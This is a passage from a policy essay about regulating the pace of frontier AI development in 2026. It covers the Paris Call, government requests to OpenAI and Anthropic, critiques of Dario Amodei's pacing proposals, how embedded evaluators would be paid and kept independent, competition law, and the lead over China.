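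The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has more signatories and even less detail. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

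Governments have also asked companies to hold back particular work. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In early December, according to a New York Times report relayed by Digg, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography after their models found weaknesses in it. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

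These were requests, which a company may decline. The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an order, and Anthropic complied although it disagreed. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a company that has received one order will take the next request more seriously. But a company can challenge the legal grounds for an order, and outsiders can at least see that a government made the decision. When a company agrees to a private request, outsiders may never learn why a model or a result stayed hidden.

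### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei should not be the one to set the pace of frontier AI development. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise any part that gets in its way. He would rather regulators used the powers they have, and cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

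Karpf's best argument is against relying on voluntary embedded evaluators. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects voluntary evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who does the same work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join the company.

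The November proposals would address part of this problem. If companies had a legal duty to admit evaluators, they couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome report, and an agency with power over training runs could act on the evaluators' findings. The proposals don't resolve how evaluators are paid. A levy on developers could fund a public body that hires the evaluators, so that at least their salaries wouldn't come directly from the companies they assess.

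In early December, a leaked draft of federal legislation written by Anthropic, which would have overridden state laws, gave some support to Karpf's wider suspicion that the proposals will be weakened when they conflict with Anthropic's interests. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reprints Amodei's reply of 7 December in translation. In that translation, he admits that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that the clauses on state law were too broad. He denies that the company has given up on strict rules and says it will support all five of his principles, with federal law mainly as a floor that states may exceed.

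Amodei had said the same about state law in the November essay, so the leaked draft was weaker than his public position. The draft may have been a clumsy attempt at compromise, as he suggests. Either way, the wording of the bills Anthropic supports in 2027 will be better evidence than the essays.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state law and about keeping companies liable for harm even when they comply with regulations, but he considers Amodei's plan inadequate. He thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei's strategy is to build the leading models responsibly so that others copy Anthropic's standards. If those standards are "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, the strategy spreads them and also speeds up the race.

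The disagreement depends on how hard it is to control AI more capable than people. Pauses of months could be enough if this is an engineering problem that more time and testing can solve, but if nobody yet knows how to solve it, a 90-day wait only postpones the failure. Amodei's fifth principle could work even then, because it would prohibit crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards, but only if the agency were willing to maintain that prohibition for years.

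Other critics doubt the danger itself. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who says the big companies are all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The best reply so far comes from METR, which assessed Anthropic and attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI.

### Smaller firms, competition law and China

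Critics often complain that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls pacing a moat and finds it telling that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei within hours. Defenders usually reply that the rules would exempt small companies. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal covered only developers that had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

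The exemption protects start-ups, but not a company that has just passed its cutoff and is still trying to catch up. How much that company suffers depends on the rule. The leader reaches a capability threshold first, so rivals can close the gap while it waits. A wait that applies to everyone preserves the existing order, which benefits the leader. Security requirements favour the richest companies most, because protecting weights from a hostile state costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. They also make it very hard to publish the weights of a model past the threshold. That may be the right outcome for a dangerous model, but it would remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competitors.

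Competition law is a reason to prefer legislation to a private agreement. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to release nothing better for three months would look much like an agreement between manufacturers to restrict output, which American antitrust law generally forbids. Each company is free to delay its own model independently, as both did in the autumn. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A law that imposes the same wait on every company removes most of the difficulty because the companies no longer need to make an agreement with each other.

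The objection about China is that American companies would slow down and Chinese ones wouldn't. Amodei takes this seriously, and it is one of his reasons for rejecting a full stop. He argues that the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead, and can protect the rest by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees and, based on what he knows of them, supports the three export-control bills that Amodei backs. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, has opposed Amodei on China all year.

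The strength of the objection depends partly on the size of the lead, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months at most. A wait that sets developers back 36 days a year would use up a six-month lead in about five years, while one that sets them back 180 days a year would use it up in one. The longer delay arises when each new model greatly speeds up research, so the wait uses up the lead fastest when it is most needed. A national law could probably handle the first case on its own, but the second would need an agreement with China or much tighter export controls. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House has taken towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline falls far short of an agreed limit that both sides can verify.

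A federal law isn't close to passing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, but it would need the signature of a president who has told the companies to police themselves. California is likely to act sooner, and SB 27 would then be the first real test of a legal limit on pace.
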